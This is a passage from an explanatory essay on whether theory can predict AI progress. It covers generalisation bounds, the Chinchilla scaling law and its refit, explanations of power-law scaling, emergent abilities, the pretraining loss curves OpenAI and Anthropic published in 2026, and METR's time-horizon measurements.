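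The theory also led to a new training rule, which updates a parameter only when the examples in a batch push it consistently enough in one direction. Litman and Guo tried it on a small transformer that learned division in modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often memorise the examples long before they generalise. The transformer reached 95% accuracy on new problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard method. They also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed. Accuracy was 64.1% with the new rule and 56.6% with the standard method. This result shows that the rule can help a small language model cope with bad data, but it does not test the theory on pretraining.

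Li and Xu instead measure the complexity of each trained network separately, where older bounds used one figure for a whole class of networks. They prove a bound for fully connected networks, such as multilayer perceptrons. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is:

gap ≲ √( (1/n) × Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) × rₗ )

- The gap is the generalisation gap, measured here in loss.
- The sum runs over the layers, and dₗ is the width of layer l.
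- rₗ is roughly the number of independent directions that the features entering layer l actually use.

A wide layer adds little to the bound if its features vary in only a few directions. Li and Xu found that large networks often compress their features in this way. In their widest network for handwritten digits, one layer received 4,096 features that varied in only about 59 directions. As they enlarged the network from 6 million to 115 million parameters, their measure of complexity fell by a quarter.

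The numbers are still far too large to guarantee anything. For the widest network trained on digits, the measure was 48 million and there were 60,000 training images. The square root of that ratio is about 28, while the actual gap in error was 0.021. The gap also did not shrink steadily as the measure fell, although the two moved together more closely in a second experiment on CIFAR-10. The main theorem also depends on how features behave across all possible data, which nobody can observe. Li and Xu give a version that uses only training data, but it requires a condition, and they describe verifying that condition as an open problem. They did not test language models.

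### The case for "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues think work of this kind will grow into a science they call learning mechanics. It would describe how a network changes during training, much as branches of physics describe motion, and it would predict averages over the whole network rather than individual parameters. They offer five lines of evidence for this view.

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
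2. Limits such as infinite width reveal behaviour that also appears in finite networks.
3. Simple formulas describe some overall measurements, including the way loss falls as models grow.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, as the maximal update parametrisation does for width and step size.
5. Very different systems behave alike. Image generators with different designs, for instance, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

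The fifth is encouraging because behaviour that many systems share may have a simple common cause. But how similar different networks' internal features appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

Simon and colleagues also set seven standards for a finished theory. It should start from a basic description of training (fundamental), make exact quantitative statements (mathematical) and pass repeatable experimental tests (predictive). It should cover training, internal features and final weights together (comprehensive), be simple enough to give insight (intuitive) and help engineers with tasks such as designing datasets (useful). It should also come with a clear account of where it breaks down (humble). Current work falls well short of these standards, and they admit that understanding "remains primitive". They hope to see their ten main open questions solved within a decade.

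When critics object that decades of work have produced no theory, Simon and colleagues reply that the most informative networks are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree that large language models are too complicated to explain in full for now, but expect theories of smaller parts to be useful first. Some critics think the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think it needs both. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think people and AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs together, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand.

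### Engineering without a settled theory

*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted on GreaterWrong, welcomes the survey but doubts its title. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that researchers already knew. The main exception is the rules for scaling up training settings, and the reviewer thinks people could have found those by experiment or with much simpler models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models. But those conversations were private, and Simon and colleagues do point to practical uses. The reviewer's other criticism is harder to answer. Learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithms inside any particular network, so even complete success would leave much of deep learning unexplained.

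A commenter on the review drew a more hopeful lesson, suggesting that if sophisticated theories of learning cannot explain the leading models, the missing complexity may lie in the data. The reviewer replied that a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data, so the learning method must matter too. Both points are compatible with the two-weight example, where the training procedure affects which answer is chosen and whether that answer is right depends on the true rule.

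*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, gives a philosophical account of how the field manages without a theory. According to Nguyen, other sciences usually build reliable technology on prior understanding, while AI developers rely mainly on what he calls operational rigour, meaning careful testing, monitoring and measurement of performance. They build a system, score it on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), keep the changes that raise the score and repeat. Medicine also uses treatments that nobody fully understands, but practical and ethical limits prevent doctors from experimenting this quickly.

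Nguyen does not think AI has to work this way. Earlier approaches had stronger theory, and future ones may have it again. He warns that good scores are not enough to ensure safety, because developers also need to know whether a system will pursue the intended goals in situations they did not test. The mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman likewise calls for more theory. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he describes mathematics as critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously.

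### Can theory predict a frontier model before training?

None of these theories can predict before training what a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) will be able to do, and the reasons differ.

| Explanation | What a forecaster would need | Use for a frontier model before training |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | The quantity that training minimises | None yet, because nobody knows that quantity for deep networks in general |
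| Lazy limit | The starting network and the structure of the data | Little, because the theory leaves out feature learning |
| Maximal update parametrisation | A smaller model with well-tuned settings | Suggests good training settings, not abilities |
| PAC-Bayes and compression | The trained model, or a short description of it | None until training ends |
| Litman and Guo | Measurements from the training run itself | None until training is under way |
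| Li and Xu | The features of the trained network | None until training ends, and the proof covers only fully connected networks |

Nguyen names infinite-width limits and scaling laws as two frameworks that do extend to larger models. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute. They can forecast a model's final loss, but developers have to fit them to smaller models first. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably derive the numbers in these formulas from the data and the design of the network.

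A better theory of generalisation would not be enough either, because most of the guarantees apply to new examples from the same source as the training data, whereas people want to know whether a model will write a large program or solve an unfamiliar research problem. Nguyen points out that researchers have no dependable way to tell when a task falls outside what a model was trained on. Simon and colleagues still list as an open question whether solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning can usefully describe reinforcement learning, which is behind some of the recent gains.

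## Why do models improve so regularly with size, and can the pattern be extrapolated?

Developers use scaling laws to predict loss without knowing why it falls so regularly, which makes these laws a good test of whether a confident forecast needs a theory. The formulas have worked well over the range researchers have tested. Their reliability beyond that range depends on constants that are hard to measure and on why loss follows the formulas.

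### The scaling-law formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most widely used scaling law gives the loss after pretraining as:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss on new text.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, a floor that no increase in N or D can get below. It is usually above zero because people can continue the same text in many ways.
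- A / N^α is the extra loss from the limited size of the model.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training data.

Researchers choose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the losses of smaller models.

The two fractions are power laws, so multiplying N by a given factor always changes the model-size term by the same proportion. If α is 0.34, ten times as many parameters cut that term to 46% of its previous value, whether the model grows from one million parameters to ten million or from 100 billion to a trillion. According to Zhao and Ren's *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), halving the model-size term takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, or about 7.7 times as many if α is 0.34. By the same formula, halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens if β is 0.28. Each further halving requires multiplying by the same factor again.

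*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) made such formulas famous by showing that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute. Its joint formula had no floor, so it implied that unlimited scale would take the loss to zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) used the formula above. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had favoured spending most of the extra compute on larger models. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers looked for the source of this disagreement. One possible explanation is that Kaplan's team counted a model's size without the parameters that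 turn tokens into numbers.

Hoffmann and colleagues then followed their rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Many researchers now call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

### Two fits and two floors

The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula works out as follows.

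1. The model-size term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, or about 0.083.
2. The data term is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28, or about 0.163.
3. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.

Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about 100 times the compute. The two terms then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%. This change does not directly measure how much the model's abilities improve.

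Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The two sets of constants compare as follows.

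| | 2022 constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times as many of each | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Further reduction possible through scale | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The 2022 constants and the refit predict similar losses for a model of Chinchilla's size, but their predictions diverge for larger models. For a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the 2022 constants predict a loss just below the refitted floor, so if the refit is right, no amount of scaling by this recipe would reach that loss. Reaching a loss of 1.89 would take about five times Chinchilla's compute according to the 2022 constants, and 100 times according to the refit.

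Part of the difference comes from a mistake in the 2022 fitting program, which averaged its errors over the models instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers caused it to stop too early. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that one of the reported margins of error was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit matches the reconstructed data better, but its estimate of the floor still has a standard error of 0.03.

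The practical advice about how much data to use held up better than the estimate of the loss floor. The refit implies that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the 2022 guidance still held after several changes to the analysis. Researchers can test that guidance on models they have already trained, but they cannot observe the floor in the same way, because the colour scale on the chart stopped at a loss of 2.00, well above either estimate of the floor.

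### Why would loss follow a power law?

Simon and colleagues answer this question with "We still do not know." Several candidate explanations exist, each with different implications for when the pattern would change.

One explanation is based on the number of ways in which data vary. A photograph consists of millions of numbers, but photographs of one face differ mainly in a few ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. In mathematical terms, they lie near a surface with only a few dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides this surface into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each. Making the regions half as wide takes 4 times as many regions in two dimensions, but 1,024 times as many in ten. Models therefore improve more slowly with size when the data vary in more ways. The theory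 predicts an exponent of about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so an α of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to the amount of data. The predicted exponents matched experiments on artificial tasks with a controlled number of dimensions, but the match was less clear for standard image datasets. The paper also showed that the slope depends on which resource is in short supply. If developers keep widening a model without adding data, its loss approaches a plateau set by the dataset, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the width. A bend in the curve could therefore simply mean that developers have let one resource fall behind. The slope could also change if fine details of the data vary in more ways than the broad outlines, because the slope depends on the number of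 dimensions at the level of detail the model has reached.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If the text calls on skill number k with a frequency proportional to 1/k², the sum of 1/k² over all the skills after the first ten is about 1/10, and over those after the first 100 about 1/100. A model that learns ten times as many skills therefore cuts its remaining loss, which comes from the skills it hasn't learned, to about a tenth. More generally, if the frequencies fall as k^−(α+1), the remaining loss falls as n^−α, where n is the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the remaining loss follows the same power law in model size.

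They tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is weaker. When they sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill, the group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with an expected 1.08. They put the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

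The constants in the Chinchilla formula offer another test of the skills account, which predicts that β should equal α / (1 + α). The result depends on which fit one uses. The 2022 constants give a predicted β of 0.25, fairly close to the fitted value of 0.28, but the refitted constants give a predicted β of 0.26 and a fitted value of 0.37.

If the skills account is right, the power law lasts only as long as rarer skills keep following the same pattern of frequencies. Zhao and Ren studied a similar model with a finite list of features to learn. They found that once nearly all the features have appeared in the training data, the remaining error falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. If the power law ended this way, the model would have learned almost everything it could from its text, and the loss would settle at the floor.

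A third explanation is that wider models have less interference between their representations of different tokens. A language model represents each token as a direction in a space, and the model's width is the number of dimensions in that space. A model may have more than 50,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. They overlap, and each token interferes slightly with others. Researchers call this superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when many directions are spread as evenly as possible, the square of a typical overlap is about one over the width. If interference causes the extra loss, doubling the width should halve that loss.

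In their simplified model, this rule held for many patterns of frequency. When they suppressed superposition, loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the skills account. In four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the exponent for width was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This account has better evidence from real language models than the geometric or skills account, but the simplified model leaves out the layers that process text and does not explain how loss depends on the amount of data.

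Liu and colleagues expect the pattern to change above about 70 billion parameters, because developers have mostly made their largest models deeper rather than wider. Errors made while processing the text should then matter more, and nobody knows how quickly those errors fall with depth. Widening a model also requires many more parameters. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grew roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so doubling the width took almost six times as many. They conclude that this kind of scaling is nearing its limits because it is inefficient.

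These explanations may be partly compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a single model that includes the skills and geometric accounts as special cases. The sharper disagreement is over whether the exponent depends on the data. Bahri and colleagues found that changing the images or adding noise strongly affected it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws even for artificial data that contained none, such as random walks on a network. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and hypothesizes that general mechanisms fix the exponents, while the data and model design change only coefficients such as A and B. If so, better data can lower the curve but not make it steeper, and forecasters can use the slope from one generation of models to predict the next. If the data determine the exponent, a new mixture of training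 text could change the slope.

### How forecast error grows with distance

Even if the formula is right, a small error in an exponent matters more the further the forecast goes beyond the data. Zhao and Ren show that this part of the error grows with the logarithm of the distance. Suppose a fitted curve is exactly right at the largest model tested, but its exponent is wrong by 0.02, the standard error of both exponents in the Chinchilla refit. The forecast for that term will be off by about 5% at ten times the size and about 15% at 1,000 times. These errors are modest. Having to estimate the floor at the same time is a larger problem, because a steeper curve with a high floor can look almost the same as a shallower curve with a low one.

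Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this ambiguity in *Ambiguous Fits*. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, reaching the same loss took 14 to 146 times as much compute under the most pessimistic fit as under the most optimistic. Some of this spread arose because the standard fitting program had not always found the best constants. But on an artificial dataset, where they considered only fits within 1% of the best possible, two fits still differed by a factor of about 75.

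Those factors make the disagreement look larger than it would in loss, because the curve is so flat at large scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run still has to consider the compute.

The accuracy of an extrapolation also depends on the formula used. *Skaling* (2026) compares several scaling laws on runs left out of the fitting. In four tests, the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. In one of those tests, a formula that combined features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas had less than a sixth of Chinchilla's error at the furthest distance from that range, but in another the two were almost equally accurate.

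The case for trusting the pattern is that it has held across a wide range of model sizes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put that range at six orders of magnitude and take this as a sign that the pattern reflects something fundamental about how networks learn. But they also call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and say they may break down outside the range observed so far. This record is good evidence that loss will keep falling smoothly for a while, but weaker evidence for any particular set of constants. The models used to fit the Chinchilla constants, for example, differed in size by a factor of only about 230.

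### Does a forecast need a theory?

Scientists have often made good predictions from regularities they couldn't yet explain. Simon and colleagues mention physical laws that people discovered in measurements and explained only later, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler predicted that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun in November 1631. The astronomer Pierre Gassendi saw it happen, more than half a century before Isaac Newton published the theory of gravity that explained Kepler's laws.

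Moore's law is a closer comparison to AI than Kepler's laws, which describe planets repeating the same orbits. A forecast for the next language model concerns a size that nobody has tried, and Moore's law likewise made predictions about chips that nobody had yet built. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and people who simply extended the trend did well. But chip companies also used the trend as a planning target, so their own efforts helped make it come true.

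In their scenarios for AI, Bengio and colleagues include two examples of other trends that stopped. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed once researchers had made the easier discoveries their methods allowed. Nobody could have told where either trend would end from the rising part of its curve alone.

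The aircraft example is also evidence against the idea that a theory of deep learning would settle whether the trend can be extrapolated. By 1960, engineers understood flight far better than anyone now understands deep learning, and they knew how to build aircraft that flew faster than sound. Speeds still levelled off, for practical reasons that could not have been predicted from a theory of flight alone. The antibiotic example is closer to the skills account of scaling, in which a method works steadily until there is little left to find.

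Lists of examples cannot show how often such extrapolations succeed. People remember Kepler's and Moore's laws because they lasted, and the scenario writers chose aircraft and antibiotics as examples of trends that didn't. But the successes do show that people can sometimes predict without a theory. A developer who has trained a series of models can reasonably forecast the loss of one ten times as large if the design and data stay much the same. The developer can check the method by using the smaller models to predict the loss of the largest one already trained.

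The rule that a forecast needs a theory, a derived limit or a timetable of breakthroughs is more persuasive at long range. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, and at that pace it would grow 300-fold in about three and a half years. Over that range, the data in *Ambiguous Fits* could not distinguish between forecasts that differed many times over in cost. The fitted floor applies to one kind of model and one collection of text, and even for those the two Chinchilla fits disagree about where it lies, so it is not a derived limit on AI. The rule is therefore too strict for a forecast of the next model's loss, but reasonable for a confident forecast several years ahead that rests on the curve alone.

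### What a theory would add

Newton's theory explained why Kepler's laws worked. It also showed that they are only approximate, because the planets pull on one another, and it let astronomers calculate the deviations. A theory of scaling would be similarly useful if it could predict where the power law fails.

Working out the data exponent from the text itself could also help researchers choose between fits. The two sets of Chinchilla constants differ most in the floor and the data exponent, and the set with the steeper data curve has the higher floor. If the exponent were known, researchers would have one fewer constant to estimate and could estimate the floor more accurately.

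*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards this with the following argument.

1. Tokens that are far apart are less strongly related than tokens that are close together. Over a distance of n tokens, the relationship weakens as n^−β. (This β is a property of the text and differs from the β in the Chinchilla formula.)
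2. A model can learn a relationship only if it stands out from random noise in the training data. With P training tokens, the noise is proportional to one over the square root of P.
3. More data therefore reveals relationships over longer distances, and the amount of earlier text that the model can use grows as P^(1/(2β)).
4. Seeing more of the earlier text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^−γ.
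5. Together, these steps imply that the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β for a collection of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes closely matched the losses of small language models trained on each collection, without any adjustment to fit. The researchers describe theirs as the first theory to predict these exponents for modern language models trained on natural text. The theory also predicts that more data should stop helping in this way once the usable stretch of text reaches the longest passage the model can take in.

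The theory assumes that a model quickly learns most of the structure in the stretch of text it can use, which may not hold for every design. It covers the effect of more data when model size and compute are not limiting. Nobody has tested it at the scale of a frontier model. Even a complete version would describe only a given way of training on a given kind of text. As Zhao and Ren point out, changing the training method or the data can alter the curve itself.

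## Does better prediction of text tell us what a model will be able to do?

Most people care about a model's loss only as a clue to what the model can do. Even if we knew a future model's loss exactly, we would still have to work out whether the model could debug a large program or prove a theorem. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether anyone can predict such abilities.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

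Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was arithmetic in the GPT-3 family of models. The smaller models scored close to zero on problems such as three-digit addition, but scores jumped at about 13 billion parameters. Loss, which measures error in predicting text, had fallen smoothly as the models grew. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such jumps by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

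Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If only an exact match counts, a sum with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as nonsense. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved gradually. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

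A task with 20 steps shows how this happens. Suppose that any mistake ruins the result, that mistakes on different steps are independent, and that each model in the table is ten times the size of the one above it. The error rate on a single step halves with each tenfold increase in size, so it follows a power law, like the reducible part of loss in a scaling law.

| Error rate per step | Accuracy per step | Success on all 20 steps |
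|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the smallest model would almost certainly solve none, the next would solve about one, and the model three sizes above that would solve 60. The success rate is the per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power, so its logarithm is 20 times the logarithm of the accuracy. A researcher who measured single steps, or who plotted the logarithm of the success rate on a large enough test, would see steady progress.

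Schaeffer and colleagues explain how smooth improvement can produce a jump, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. Forecasting it requires knowing how many steps the task has and whether the model can notice its own mistakes, and loss doesn't provide either. On a 20-step task, a model that makes errors on 10% of steps would succeed 12% of the time if it repaired none of them, and 36% of the time if it caught and repaired half. Loss is also an average over all the tokens in a text, and only a few of them may depend on the skill in question.

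### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

OpenAI used the logarithm in this way before it finished training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The report also described a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

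Later studies disagree about how often such forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that performance on tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, finding that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

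The two studies may disagree largely because they were designed differently. Krajewski and colleagues held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, while Lourie and colleagues compared results across varied experiments. Test scores, like loss, seem easiest to forecast for a larger version of the same training recipe. Both studies are about pretraining, so they don't show what reinforcement learning will add.

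### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves revealed

Leading developers had long kept the losses of their best models secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which carries the same information as loss. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.904, or about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

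GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76. If the company used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose from about 40% with GPT-4 to 47% at that point, which looks like a small change.

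The decline was also uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line through 2026 would have badly underestimated the fall.

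The scaling laws relate loss to model size and data, not to dates, so this doesn't contradict them. But a developer can change its methods, which limits the laws' use for predicting when a model will arrive. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier one.

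Some of the bend may come from the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the curve's shape was an artefact, and that OpenAI admitted the sample was small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the acceleration. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, so a fault in OpenAI's sample is a less likely explanation. The post also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

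### Similar loss, very different abilities

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but his main objection was that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The following figures for OpenAI's models come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

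| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines results from many tests. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its loss figure is for the model before that stage.

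The research organisation Epoch AI, which created the index, gives slightly different scores of about 129 for GPT-4o and 147 for o3. On its scale, the best models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so the 18-point gap between them equals about three years of progress at that pace. Reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model yet and said its loss had improved about as the scaling laws predicted. Epoch AI scores it at 137.6, below the 142.7 of o1, which had come out two months earlier. GPT-4.1, released in April, scored 137.5. OpenAI then announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers because GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better at a much lower price. Although the scaling laws had forecast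 the loss correctly, OpenAI could not use them to predict whether the model would be worth running.

Loss is more informative about capability when models go through similar later training. Among seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, four of them released, a lower loss went with a higher capability score in all but one neighbouring pair. But the rise in score for a given fall in loss varied widely. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, loss fell by 0.005 and the score rose by 2.8 points. According to 凤凰网, the analysis by Cotra and colleagues also found that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in its loss.

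### The unknown floor

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports four difficulties that Pachocki listed with his own proposal. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from tests of particular abilities, it ignores progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor, which is the irreducible loss in the scaling-law formula. If the floor for OpenAI's sample of code were 0.70, the November model would be within 0.032 of it and could never reach 0.68. If the floor were 0.50, most of the improvement possible after GPT-4 would still lie ahead.

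Even if we knew the lowest loss a model could reach, that floor would not be a limit on its abilities. Larsen and colleagues think that post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. The step from GPT-4o to o3 makes this more plausible because it brought a large gain in ability with almost no change in loss, but it doesn't show how far such gains can go. People who expect abilities to plateau therefore need evidence about reinforcement learning as well as evidence that loss is levelling off.

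Larsen and colleagues also give an example in which loss does not reflect ability at all. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler changes to the training objective or the tokens could also raise the loss without making the model less useful.

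### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures ability directly, by comparing models with people on the same tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon as follows.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. Where it can, it times people doing them.
2. The model attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time increases:

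P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the time horizon, where the chance of success is 50%.
- β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

With a horizon of 27 hours and β equal to 1, for example, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, half of those that take 27 hours, and a quarter of those that take 81 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and the model may finish them much faster.

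*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimates that GPT-4o had a time horizon of about five minutes and o3 about two hours on a revised set of 228 tasks. These estimates confirm that we can learn little from a model's loss about its ability to do work of this kind.

By March 2026 those tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR therefore added harder tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of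 about one hour. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference. Developers can automatically reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, but they may wait months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results are evidence of a lag rather than a fixed barrier.

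### How far ahead can the trend be extended?

Small differences in the doubling time have large effects over two years. The table starts from 27 hours and uses four doubling times that METR has published. The last column assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Horizon after two years | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | about 2,700 hours | about 16 months |
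| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised tasks | about 1,300 hours | about 7 months |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, original tasks | about 580 hours | about 3 months |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to 2025 | about 290 hours | about 7 weeks |

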